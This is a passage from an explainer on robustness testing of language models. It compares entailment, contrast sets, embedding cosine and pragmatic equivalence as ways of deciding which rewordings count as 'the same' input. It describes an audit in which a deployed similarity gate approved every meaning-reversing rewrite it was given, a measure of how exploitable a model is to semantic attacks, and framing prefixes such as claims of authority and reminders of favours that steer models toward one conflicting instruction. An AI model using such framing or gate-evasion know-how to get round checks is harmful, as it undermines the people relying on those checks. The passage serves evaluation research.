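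These methods make the problem worse by trying substitutions until the label flips, because changing a text's sentiment is a reliable way to flip its sentiment label. The successful substitutions will therefore include more texts whose meaning has changed than a random sample would. Newer studies usually check the rewordings before testing the model. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), human annotators agreed with the automatic filter on more than 92 per cent of the paraphrases it had passed.

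### How small shifts add up

Few paraphrases have exactly the same meaning. "Medicine", for example, covers syrups and injections, which "tablets" does not. Liu and Soh discuss the sentences "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge". An earlier survey rejected this pair because the second sentence could be true while the bridge is still half built. Liu and Soh accept it because most people would read the two sentences alike. Both positions are defensible, and a test has to set how much difference in meaning it allows.

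Once a test tolerates small differences, they can accumulate. A lenient judge might accept each step in this chain:

1. Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?
2. Can I take a painkiller like ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?
3. Can I take an ordinary painkiller with my blood-pressure tablets?
4. Can I take an ordinary painkiller like paracetamol with my blood-pressure tablets?
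5. Can I take paracetamol with my blood-pressure tablets?

The first question needs a cautious answer, while the answer to the last is usually yes. Strict two-way entailment would have prevented the chain because it is transitive. If A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. Meaning drifts easily under the looser one-way rule. "I took ibuprofen" and "I took paracetamol" both entail "I took a painkiller", so the rule connects the two drugs in two steps.

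This affects software that sorts texts into groups by meaning. To save time, it may compare each new text with one representative of a group instead of every member. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses this shortcut and notes that the shortcut assumes equivalence is transitive. If the representative is "an ordinary painkiller", a tolerant test could put ibuprofen and paracetamol in the same group.

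The evidence on how far real paraphrases drift is mixed. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, instructed each time to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and it fell furthest when the chain included three different models. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, similarity dropped at the first paraphrase and then stayed roughly level for most models, with a slight tendency to alternate between two states. That study used single sentences and paragraphs, which have less detail to lose, so text length may explain part of the difference.

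*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) shows that whether a rephrased text is close enough to the original also depends on its use. After five rounds of rephrasing hospital notes, classifiers could predict patient readmission about as well as before, but they had become steadily worse at assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on fine clinical details that the rephrasing left out. A tester who builds paraphrases in several steps should at least compare every version with the original, since comparing it only with the previous version would miss a chain like the one about painkillers.

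### Rules in place of a distance

Another way to use meaning is to specify how one text turns into another instead of measuring how far apart they are. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska build such a definition from three parts.

The first part is the oracle, which in their version also rejects any input that does not belong to the task. An oracle for judging film reviews, for example, rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto. The second is a linguistic rule, which takes a text and a task and produces a set of new texts that the oracle does not reject. Their example is shallow negation, which can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". It can't produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", because that has one negation inside another.

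The third part is the standard the model has to meet. Let p be its performance on the original text or texts, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and let p′ be its performance on the texts that the rule produces. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

average of p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the model passes with an average of 0.85 or more on the negated reviews.

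This test requires correct output, unlike the ordinary local test. For shallow negation, the correct label is the opposite of the original's, so a classifier that calls every film good would fail. The number of changed words does not matter, so "a bad film" is as valid a test as inserting "not".

The definition compares the model only with its own earlier performance, so a poor model passes if it is equally poor on the new texts. For that reason, p has to appear next to the verdict. Each result also covers only one rule. A model that is robust to shallow negation may not be robust to sarcasm or double negatives, and someone has to write a rule for each. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that negating arbitrary sentences is still hard for programs, and suggest using templates or a language model whose output people check, in which case those people serve as the oracle.

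### Pairs with a known change of meaning

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) have experts on a task write close variants of a test question, usually changing the right answer. Each group of variants is called a contrast set. In one of their examples, the model must say whether a caption is true of a pair of photographs. The true caption says that two chow dogs are face to face, and the variants change "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats. For the ibuprofen question, a contrast set might contain the "without" version and the same question about paracetamol.

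Their formal definition includes a distance, but in practice the experts decide what is "similar but meaningfully different". The experts write the variants without looking at any model's answers, so that the set does not reflect the quirks of one model. About a week of one person's work produced some 1,000 examples.

Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also use a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each of four items, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. A low score is good evidence that the model has missed a relevant difference, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has missed none, because nobody can write every variant of a question.

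Contrast sets usually change the content a little. Changing only the word order can alter the meaning just as much, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) collected 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, only some of which are paraphrases. They produced the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Models trained on earlier collections labelled fewer than 40 per cent of pairs correctly, which is worse than random guessing, so they had evidently learned to treat shared words as shared meaning. After training that included PAWS, accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

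Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and swapping words blindly gives little control over what changes. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) edits a representation of the sentence's meaning instead. A parser converts the sentence into a graph, where nodes stand for things and events, and links show who does what to whom. A program changes the graph, and a generator writes a new sentence from it. If the program swaps the two roles in "The snake bites the tiger", the result is "The tiger bites the snake". The program can also add a negation, delete a detail, or replace a word with its opposite or a broader term.

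Finally, an entailment model checks the result. For this study, Li and colleagues kept only pairs that the model labelled as contradictions with more than 90 per cent confidence. Two annotators looked at 200 of these pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. That figure applies to the clearest changes, because the filter had removed the subtle ones. Replacements by a broader term made up only 5 to 8 per cent of the remaining pairs. The annotators also judged only whether the meaning differed, so their agreement does not confirm that the intended edit was made. They rated the new sentence as less fluent than the original in 34 to 45 per cent of cases.

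The graph leaves out some parts of meaning, including tense. "I took ibuprofen with my tablets" and "I will take ibuprofen with my tablets" can have the same graph, although the first calls for advice on what to watch for and the second for advice on whether to take the ibuprofen.

### When the judge is a model

Researchers who need thousands of paraphrases can rarely have people check them all, so they often use a language model to select the ones that keep the original meaning. Like the model being studied, this model can be wrong about meaning, so the study's results depend on its accuracy.

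Even high average agreement with people reveals little about how well a model judge detects subtle changes in meaning if those changes are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of paraphrases contain a small shift in meaning. A judge that approved every paraphrase would miss all of these and still be right 95 per cent of the time. Two papers report such averages. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the model judge agreed with human annotators 94 per cent of the time on whether a change had preserved the meaning. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) gave its judge the harder job of scoring how far five answers agreed in meaning. The judge matched the experts' score exactly in 66 per cent of cases and came within one point in 91 per cent.

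In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested whether language models notice this kind of shift by changing one phrase in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or from "often" to "always". Four models then judged whether each passage had kept its meaning. In the first condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, a model reworded everything around the altered sentence. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages but were told what to check, including negation, certainty and frequency. The table shows how often each judge wrongly judged the meaning unchanged.

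| Judge | Edit alone | Edit inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Testers need a judge mainly for full rewordings, where these judges did worst. DeepSeek detected the change in one passage but still approved it, describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation. In a sample of 24 rewrites, 20 seemed to change the meaning in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. But these extra changes should have made the passages easier to reject, so they don't explain the approvals.

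The checklist helped a great deal, but it may also make judges reject good paraphrases. Kaliutau included no valid full paraphrases to measure this. One warning sign is that GLM, when given the checklist, accepted only 69 of 77 control passages in which only a heading differed.

Rejecting too many paraphrases distorts results in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues found entailment models too strict a filter for rewordings like the one about the coupon, so they had people check every paraphrase. Four people who rechecked a sample agreed well (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In three of the four datasets, the model they tested was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, which were more varied and less likely to pass two-way entailment. A strict filter would therefore have removed some of the hardest valid tests and made the model look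 more consistent than it was.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) measured how much the choice of helper models affects the results. In its main set-up, rewording turned 45.9 per cent of right answers into wrong ones. Replacing the two models that served as validator and judge lowered the figure to 36.2 per cent, and also replacing the model that wrote the rewordings lowered it only slightly further, to 34.5 per cent. The ranking of the eight tested models by fragility hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. Comparisons of fragility between models are therefore more reliable than the percentage of right answers that rewording spoils.

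Even a stable ranking does not protect against a blind spot that the judge and the tested model share. A model that ignores the difference between "often" and "always" will approve the pair as equivalent when it acts as judge, and will give both versions the same answer when tested. The test then counts the model's excess invariance as consistency. A judge from a different developer may not solve this, since all four of Kaliutau's judges made the same kind of mistake. A better precaution is to include pairs that people have confirmed differ in meaning, use full rewordings as well as single edits, and publish the share of these differing pairs that the judge wrongly approves.

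## Nearness as closeness in a vector space

A third way to define nearness is to represent each text as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and to treat two texts as near when their lists are similar. Every pair of texts gets a similarity score, whatever their wording or length. The score is graded, so a tester can use it to rank a thousand candidate rewordings, whereas an entailment test would only accept or reject each one.

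Such scores take little computation, because a program produces each embedding once and can then compare any two with simple arithmetic. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, stored embeddings for about 70 million sentences of US federal regulations, so that a program could find the stored sentences nearest to any new one. Asking people, or even a language model, to make that many comparisons would be impractical. Vectors also make optimisation possible, because a program can calculate which small change to the numbers would affect a model most and move in that direction. This is much faster than trying texts at random.

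The scores also agree fairly well with human judgement. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared the scores from six widely used encoders (models that produce embeddings) with people's similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means the encoder and the people put the pairs in the same order.

### Cosine similarity by hand

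The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), both have length 5, and the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. If c = (4, −3), the cosine of a and c is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so they are unrelated by this measure. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

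A tester has to choose a cutoff to define a neighbourhood, and the same cutoff means different things for different encoders. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, Tacheny found that the average human rating of similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 for one encoder and 0.19 for another. A cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of all pairs with one encoder and 84.5 per cent with another. These differences arise because many encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, which gives even unrelated texts a high cosine.

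To correct this, Tacheny fits a rising curve that converts each encoder's cosines into human ratings. Of the pairs with converted scores above 0.8, people also rated 79 to 86 per cent at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. With raw cosines, the range was 29 to 73 per cent. But a rising curve never changes the order of two pairs, so if an encoder places the "without" question closer to the original than the Advil version, it will still do so after the conversion.

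### Token vectors, hidden states and sentence encoders

People use "embedding space" for at least three different things, and two texts can be close in one and far apart in another.

The model first looks up each token's vector, a fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Distance in this space compares two inputs token by token.

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it combines a token with its context. They describe how the tested model itself represents an input, and some of the training methods discussed later act on them directly. But they are a doubtful measure of meaning. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that sharing a word form raised cosine similarity more than sharing a meaning did. The two uses of "bank" would therefore tend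 to be closer by cosine similarity than a pair of synonyms.

An outside sentence encoder is a separate model that produces one vector for a whole text. Its developers train it on related and unrelated texts so that the cosine between two vectors becomes a useful score. Ordinary language models get no such training. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) treats this training as the main difference among its nineteen encoders, which include Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model, and E5-Mistral-7B, an encoder built from it. A tester can use an outside encoder without access to the tested model's internals, which companies rarely give. However, the distance then depends on how the encoder represents the texts, and the tested model may represent them quite differently.

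### The continuous ball and the discrete ball

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define two neighbourhoods in the space of token vectors. The continuous ball of radius ε around a text contains every vector within distance ε. The discrete ball contains only the vectors in the continuous ball that belong to actual texts. The local test described earlier, which requires the same output throughout a neighbourhood, can use either ball.

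Suppose words lie on a line, with "good" at 0, "fine" at 1 and "bad" at 1.6. A classifier labels every point positive except those between 0.4 and 0.6 and those above 1.3. With a radius of 1.2, the discrete ball around "good" contains only "good" and "fine", and the classifier passes because it labels both positive. It fails on the continuous ball because it labels the points between 0.4 and 0.6 negative, although no word lies there. With a radius of 2, the discrete ball also contains "bad", so the classifier fails on the discrete ball too because it correctly labels "bad" negative.

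Almost all of a continuous ball is empty of words, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens supplies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Since the discrete ball is part of the continuous one, a model that passes the continuous test also passes the discrete one, but not the other way round. A proof about the continuous ball is therefore safe, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the model fails in a region that contains no words, the prover may have to shrink the radius and exclude real words that the model handles well.

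Both balls also keep the number of tokens fixed, so neither can contain a paraphrase of a different length. An outside encoder avoids this restriction because its neighbourhood contains every text whose embedding lies within some distance of the original's. The Advil version can be one of them. Nobody can list all these texts, so testers generate candidates and keep the ones that fall within that distance.

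Some encoders come with a decoder that turns vectors back into text. Kersting and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a mild and an intense version of the same passage, and the decoder produced coherent text of intermediate strength. Decoding may not fill the gaps in the space, however, because a decoder returns a sentence for any vector, and the embedding of that sentence will usually differ from the original vector.

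The ball's round shape is a further weakness. Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, generated more than 300,000 sentences from templates and studied the cloud of embeddings that each family of near-paraphrases formed. Curved surfaces fitted the clouds better than flat ones. If natural paraphrases also form curved clouds, a ball wide enough to reach both ends of a cloud also includes much of the space beside it, where sentences with other meanings may lie.

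### An audit with matched pairs

Many software systems use a cutoff on cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. A cache may reuse a stored answer if a new question is close enough to an old one, and a system of AI agents may use a cutoff to check that a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether cosine similarity suits this purpose.

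Closeness in a vector space shares a difficulty with edit distance, because reversing an instruction usually changes fewer words than restating it. Frias measured word overlap, the share of distinct tokens that two texts have in common, at about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal and about 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement. A closeness score that follows wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

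To separate the influence of wording from that of meaning, Frias had a language model generate four variants of each original text. Two kept its decision and two reversed it, and within each pair one variant shared many words with the original and the other shared few. For the instruction "Do not take ibuprofen with your blood-pressure tablets", the four might be:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
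|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Never take ibuprofen with your blood-pressure tablets." | "Avoid Advil while on antihypertensives." |
| Opposite decision | "Do take ibuprofen with your blood-pressure tablets." | "Advil is fine alongside antihypertensives." |

The test used 80 pairs, drawn from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was about whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was about whether a constraint had survived rewriting. Frias ran the pairs through nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

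The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions. If two faithful rewrites have cosines of 0.95 and 0.80, and two reversals have cosines of 0.90 and 0.70, the faithful rewrite has the higher cosine in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 0 means the reversal always has the higher cosine.

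| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals with many shared words against restatements with few, all configurations | 0.00–0.04 |
| Same against opposite decision at equal overlap, all configurations | 0.44–0.82 |
| The same, for the configuration in a deployed system | 0.44 and 0.54 |
| Reversals against paraphrases at high overlap, best two configurations | 0.79–0.90 |

The deployed system raised an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them because their cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.9997. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and had a cosine of 0.96.

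The check also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. A higher cutoff would not have separated them well from the harmful ones, because they scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the middle of the harmful rewrites' range. Even with a cutoff tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on faithful and harmful rewrites) never exceeded 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed, which are very small edits. Its performance on negation was closer to chance.

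Frias replaced the check's encoder with one of the two that did best on matched pairs, but the check still failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on a separately written set of instructions. A version that took word overlap into account reached 0.75 on one set but only 0.53 on the separately written one. An entailment model did no better on that second set, with an AUROC of 0.53. A cutoff that suits texts with high overlap is wrong for texts with low overlap, and the relation between wording and meaning depends on who writes the texts.

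The samples are small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design, and the 95 per cent interval for the highest AUROC, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Frias is the paper's only author, a single annotator supplied the labels, and one language model generated the texts. The result for the deployed check is firmer, but it covers only one system and one style of short instruction. The check caught none of the 56 harmful rewrites, which would put its true detection rate below about 5 per cent if the rewrites were a fair sample of their kind.

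### Negation can be present and count for little

When word overlap was held equal, reversing the decision moved the embedding further than preserving it did in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the best encoders separated the two quite well. Embeddings can therefore reflect negation, despite the AUROC near zero. In the comparison that produced that AUROC, every reversal shared many words with the original and every restatement shared few. An encoder that registers both wording and meaning will fail such a test whenever wording has the larger effect.

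An embedding can also encode a difference in meaning that barely affects the cosine. For example, two film reviews might have the embeddings (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2), where the first number represents the topic and the second the verdict. The sign of the second number always identifies the verdict, yet the cosine between the two embeddings is 0.92.

Real encoders behave much like this with sentiment. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven of them on film reviews. A simple classifier given the embeddings could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3 per cent accuracy. But the average cosine was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for two sentences with the same verdict than for two with opposite verdicts. The direction that separates the verdicts accounted for just 2 to 7 per cent of the variation among embeddings in the four encoders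 for which the paper reports this figure. Encoders from 2026 were no better in this respect than older ones.

Encoders that match captions to images also register the word "not". In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to the name of a concept shifted its embedding by about 31 per cent of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions. Problems arise when everything the encoders register is reduced to a single similarity score.

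A tester who relies on cosine similarity can still find a sentence's negation ranked closer to it than a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its plain negation. Of nine encoders, eight placed the negation closer and one scored a tie. The encoders did better on a large set of pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent. These paraphrases should be the easiest to recognise, but the encoders placed them closer than the negation only 77 per cent of the time.

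Cao then increased the weight of the dimensions that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. This improved results on negation tasks without retraining the encoder, so the embeddings must already have contained the information about negation.

### When the encoder and the tested model disagree

Testers often use a separate encoder to select rewordings and then examine how the tested model responds to them, as in some tests of refusals. A rewording that causes a small change in the encoder may cause a large one in the tested model. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proposes a measure of this mismatch, the attackability index, based on the greatest change in the tested model per unit of change in the encoder.

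Text changes in jumps, so they approximate the rewordings around a given text by a continuous set of directions. For each direction u they compare how far the two models' embeddings move, and square the ratio:

λ* = max over u of (movement in the tested model)² / (movement in the encoder)².

In matrix form, this is the maximum of uᵀAu / uᵀBu, where A and B record how strongly the tested model and the encoder respond to each direction u. The maximum is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, which standard software can compute.

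Suppose a question can vary in just two ways, in its formality and in the small words that connect the medicines. One unit of change has these effects:

| Direction | Encoder moves | Tested model moves | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Connecting words | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Any mixture of the two gives a value in between, so the index is 100. Suppose a tester accepts rewordings that move the encoder by at most 0.1. For embeddings of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.995, which sounds strict. Within that limit, a rewording can change formality by up to 0.05 units, which moves the tested model by 0.05, or change the connecting words by a whole unit, which moves it by 1, twenty times as far.

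Whether the model's answer changes also depends on how close the text is to a decision boundary and whether the movement leads towards it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari examined this with FinBERT, which classifies sentiment in financial news, and MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. The index greatly overestimated the risk of a changed classification, because the direction that moved FinBERT most was rarely one that changed its classification. They therefore also calculated the smallest encoder distance at which the classification should change. This estimate predicted, with an AUROC of 0.91, which sentences had a paraphrase that changed the classification within a typical distance. It was better for ranking sentences than for predicting the exact distance, which it consistently underestimated.

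A search that finds no such paraphrase is weak evidence of robustness. The number of candidates needed to cover a neighbourhood grows exponentially with the number of directions in which a text can vary, so a few dozen paraphrases leave most of the neighbourhood unexplored.

The name "attackability" is appropriate only if the encoder is right about which texts mean the same. A high index establishes only that the two models disagree. If "with" becomes "without", the tested model's output should change a lot, and an encoder that places the two texts close together is wrong. This problem could affect the FinBERT experiment. MiniLM was among the encoders that Naser Moghadasi tested, and on one set of film reviews its cosine separated positive from negative sentences by just 0.015. Some of the paraphrases it accepted may have changed the sentiment of the financial news, in which case FinBERT's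 changed classifications were correct.

### The price of noticing negation

If encoders give negation too little weight, the obvious response is to train them to give it more. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. A hedged version adds uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school". They then trained an encoder called MPNet to place each sentence near its hedged versions and away from its negations.

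The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On a search test with pairs of opposed queries and documents, where the encoder has to match both queries correctly, its score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 per cent. The original encoder scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because an encoder that is insensitive to negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, so it cannot get both right. But the score for ordinary document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8, although the average over 56 general datasets fell by less than two points.

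Ralev, Baral and colleagues found the same drawback in four encoders in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026). They trained each encoder on questions and relevant passages, with and without added near-misses, which were negations, reversed spatial relations, and role swaps such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Adding the near-misses reduced search quality on new datasets by 8 to 9 per cent for the three small encoders and by 40 per cent for the larger one. The encoders became better at separating negations and spatial reversals, but the gain for role swaps was less clear. Training typically took about four minutes per run, so the 40 per cent drop may be partly due to settings that suited the larger encoder badly.

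Ralev and colleagues argue that one cosine cannot work well both for search, which requires texts on the same topic to be close together, and for testing meaning, which requires some of those texts to be far apart. An encoder that represents a sentence as roughly the sum of its parts also loses their order, since "dog bit man" and "man bit dog" have the same sum. They take this argument from a proof about encoders for images and captions and give only an informal version for text. The experiments are consistent with the argument, but they don't rule out that a better-trained encoder could do both.

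Adding a component for one distinction has a similar drawback. Naser Moghadasi trained a small network to convert existing embeddings into ones that emphasise sentiment. The converted embeddings were 10 to 26 points better at finding sentences with the same sentiment, but their agreement with human judgements of general similarity fell by 38 to 41 points. Joining the new embedding to the old one reduced that drop to between 2 and 12 points.

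Using different measures for different purposes avoids the conflict. Cao applies the altered weights only to negation tasks and uses the original embedding for everything else. Ralev and colleagues use the cosine to find 100 candidates and a second model to check them. The second model compares every token of one text with every token of the other, and a small network trained on the resulting grid was much better than the cosine at rejecting near-misses. Averaging the best match for each token, a common shortcut, improved search but still scored near-misses as almost identical, because a sentence with swapped roles contains the same words.

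A tester could divide the work on the ibuprofen question in the same way. A cosine search through millions of logged messages would probably find the Advil version, which no search by edit distance would rank highly. It would also return the "without" version. People, or a judge already shown to be reliable on pairs like these, would then have to decide which of the two belongs in the neighbourhood.

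## Nearness as the same request in context

On the fourth view, two inputs are near each other when the sender is making the same request for the same purpose, and the wording implies the same things about the sender. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, for example, is probably deciding whether to take a painkiller, and a good answer helps with that decision. This kind of nearness is pragmatic equivalence, after pragmatics, the linguistic study of meaning in context.

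The best argument for defining nearness this way is that identical messages can need different responses. If a system prompt tells a model to translate everything the user types into Spanish, the right response to the ibuprofen question is a Spanish translation of it, whereas in a pharmacy's app the right response is medical advice. The two messages are identical, so any measure that compares only the messages gives a distance of zero.

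Different messages can also make the same request. After a model has translated one paragraph, "to English" can mean "translate this to English". In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that set a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate", fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent. Follow-up messages can rely on earlier ones to supply the action, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6 to 55.4 per cent. Users may have learned that the model can infer the action, or the change may come from ChatGPT's much larger user base in 2025. Either way, comparing messages without their context now misses more of what people are asking for.

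### What a wording implies about the sender

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action. People use sentences to ask, order, promise and warn, and the theory of speech acts separates a sentence's content from its force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains. "The music is too loud" has the content of a statement but can have the force of a request to turn it down. The pharmacist's preface keeps the question's content but changes what the sender is using it for. (Whether a stated profession should also unlock information that a model would otherwise refuse is a harder question, since the model can't verify it.)

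Another philosopher, Paul Grice, described conversation as cooperative. Speakers normally follow four maxims: they give enough information and no more, say what they believe to be true, stay relevant, and express themselves clearly. Listeners rely on this to work out things the speaker never said, which Grice called implicatures. For example, a listener may infer from "Can't I …?" that somebody has already told the asker no.

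A presupposition is something the asker takes for granted. "My blood-pressure tablets" presupposes that the asker has some, while the Advil version has no "my" and could come from a student. Some presuppositions are false or unsafe. For example, "What dose of ibuprofen is safe with my tablets?" assumes that a safe dose exists. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects real exchanges in which physicians corrected such an assumption instead of just answering the question. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), no leading model of the time corrected more than 30 per cent of the false presuppositions in a set of deliberately difficult patient questions.

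Register is the variety of language that people use in a particular situation. "Antihypertensives" belongs to the register of clinicians, so a reply to the Advil version could reasonably use technical terms too. But the word is weak evidence that the sender is a clinician, because patients with a long-term condition often pick up its vocabulary. The sender also needs the same facts whichever word they use.

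### Five versions of a judging prompt

Language models often grade the output of other models, using a prompt that describes what to assess. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording that prompt changes the grades. They took established judging prompts and had a model reword each one in four ways. For example, one rewording changed "Is the response understandable?" to "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?"

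People reviewed the rewordings for meaning, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 under a sentence encoder. Three annotators then rated how similar the tasks in each pair of prompts were, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.78, which measures how much the annotators agreed with one another, corrected for chance. They could have agreed this much even if they had all thought the tasks were different, so the average rating is better evidence that the tasks were similar.

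Five models graded the same material with all five versions of the prompt, at a temperature close to zero. Repeating a single prompt gave a kappa of 0.89 between runs, so there was little sampling noise. Across the five versions, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although its breakdown by task averages 0.40. Ten people who graded with the same prompts reached 0.80. The comparison with people is rough because the paper rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary kappa can be negative.

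The effect of wording depended on the task. Agreement was 0.69 when the models judged whether an answer followed from given evidence, and 0.28 when they scored the general quality of a reply. Rewording could also change which model ranked first. When the judge graded four models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, positions in the ranking changed in 43 per cent of comparisons between prompts, though they never changed on one set of dialogues.

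Subasic and colleagues argue both sides of whether the grades should have matched. If a sentence's meaning depends only on its parts and how they combine, and a rational judge acts on meaning, rewording should make no difference. But a reader who follows Grice might wonder why the prompt includes "easy to comprehend", infer that comprehension is in doubt, and set a higher bar. Spelling out what each score means makes the criteria more prominent, and "You are an expert evaluator" implies an authority that "You evaluate" does not. The researchers conclude that models respond to such cues, that this is useful in conversation but harmful in grading, and that expecting complete invariance is unrealistic.

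Differences could plausibly arise this way, but the experiment doesn't show that they did. If "easy to comprehend" set a higher standard, most models should have graded more strictly with that prompt. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests for directional effects like this, for example by checking whether a prompt that stresses contradictions makes a model find more of them. Subasic and colleagues instead examined whether features such as role and register affected agreement between models, and found none that reliably did. Some of the difference may also come from the prompts' literal meanings, since a text can be understandable without being easy to understand.

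The judges' grades should mostly match across all five versions, because whoever runs the evaluation wants the same thing from each, which makes the requests close to pragmatically equivalent. Sensitivity to implicature may explain why the grades vary, but it doesn't make the variation acceptable.

### Framing when there is no right answer, and when there is one

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of framing by placing a prefix before an instruction whose wording stays fixed, to change the framing without changing the task. The 400 prefixes average eight words and are based on 13 strategies, such as claiming authority, expressing urgency or reminding the model of past favours.

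Models usually follow harmless instructions, which leaves little room for a prefix to increase compliance. Geng and colleagues therefore gave each model two contradictory instructions, such as to summarise the benefits of renewable energy only in bullet points and to summarise them in a paragraph with no bullet points. With no prefix, five open models tried to follow both instructions in 75 to 97 per cent of cases. The researchers then put a prefix before the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only that instruction.

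This happened in 27 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Any extra text might draw attention to an instruction, so a control condition used nonsense text of similar length in the same place. The meaningful prefixes raised the rate by 43 to 233 per cent relative to that control. The strategies ranked in much the same order for all five models (concordance 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings). Reminders of favours, claims of official status and direct commands worked best. The ten strongest prefixes succeeded in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and the ten weakest in less than 11 per cent.

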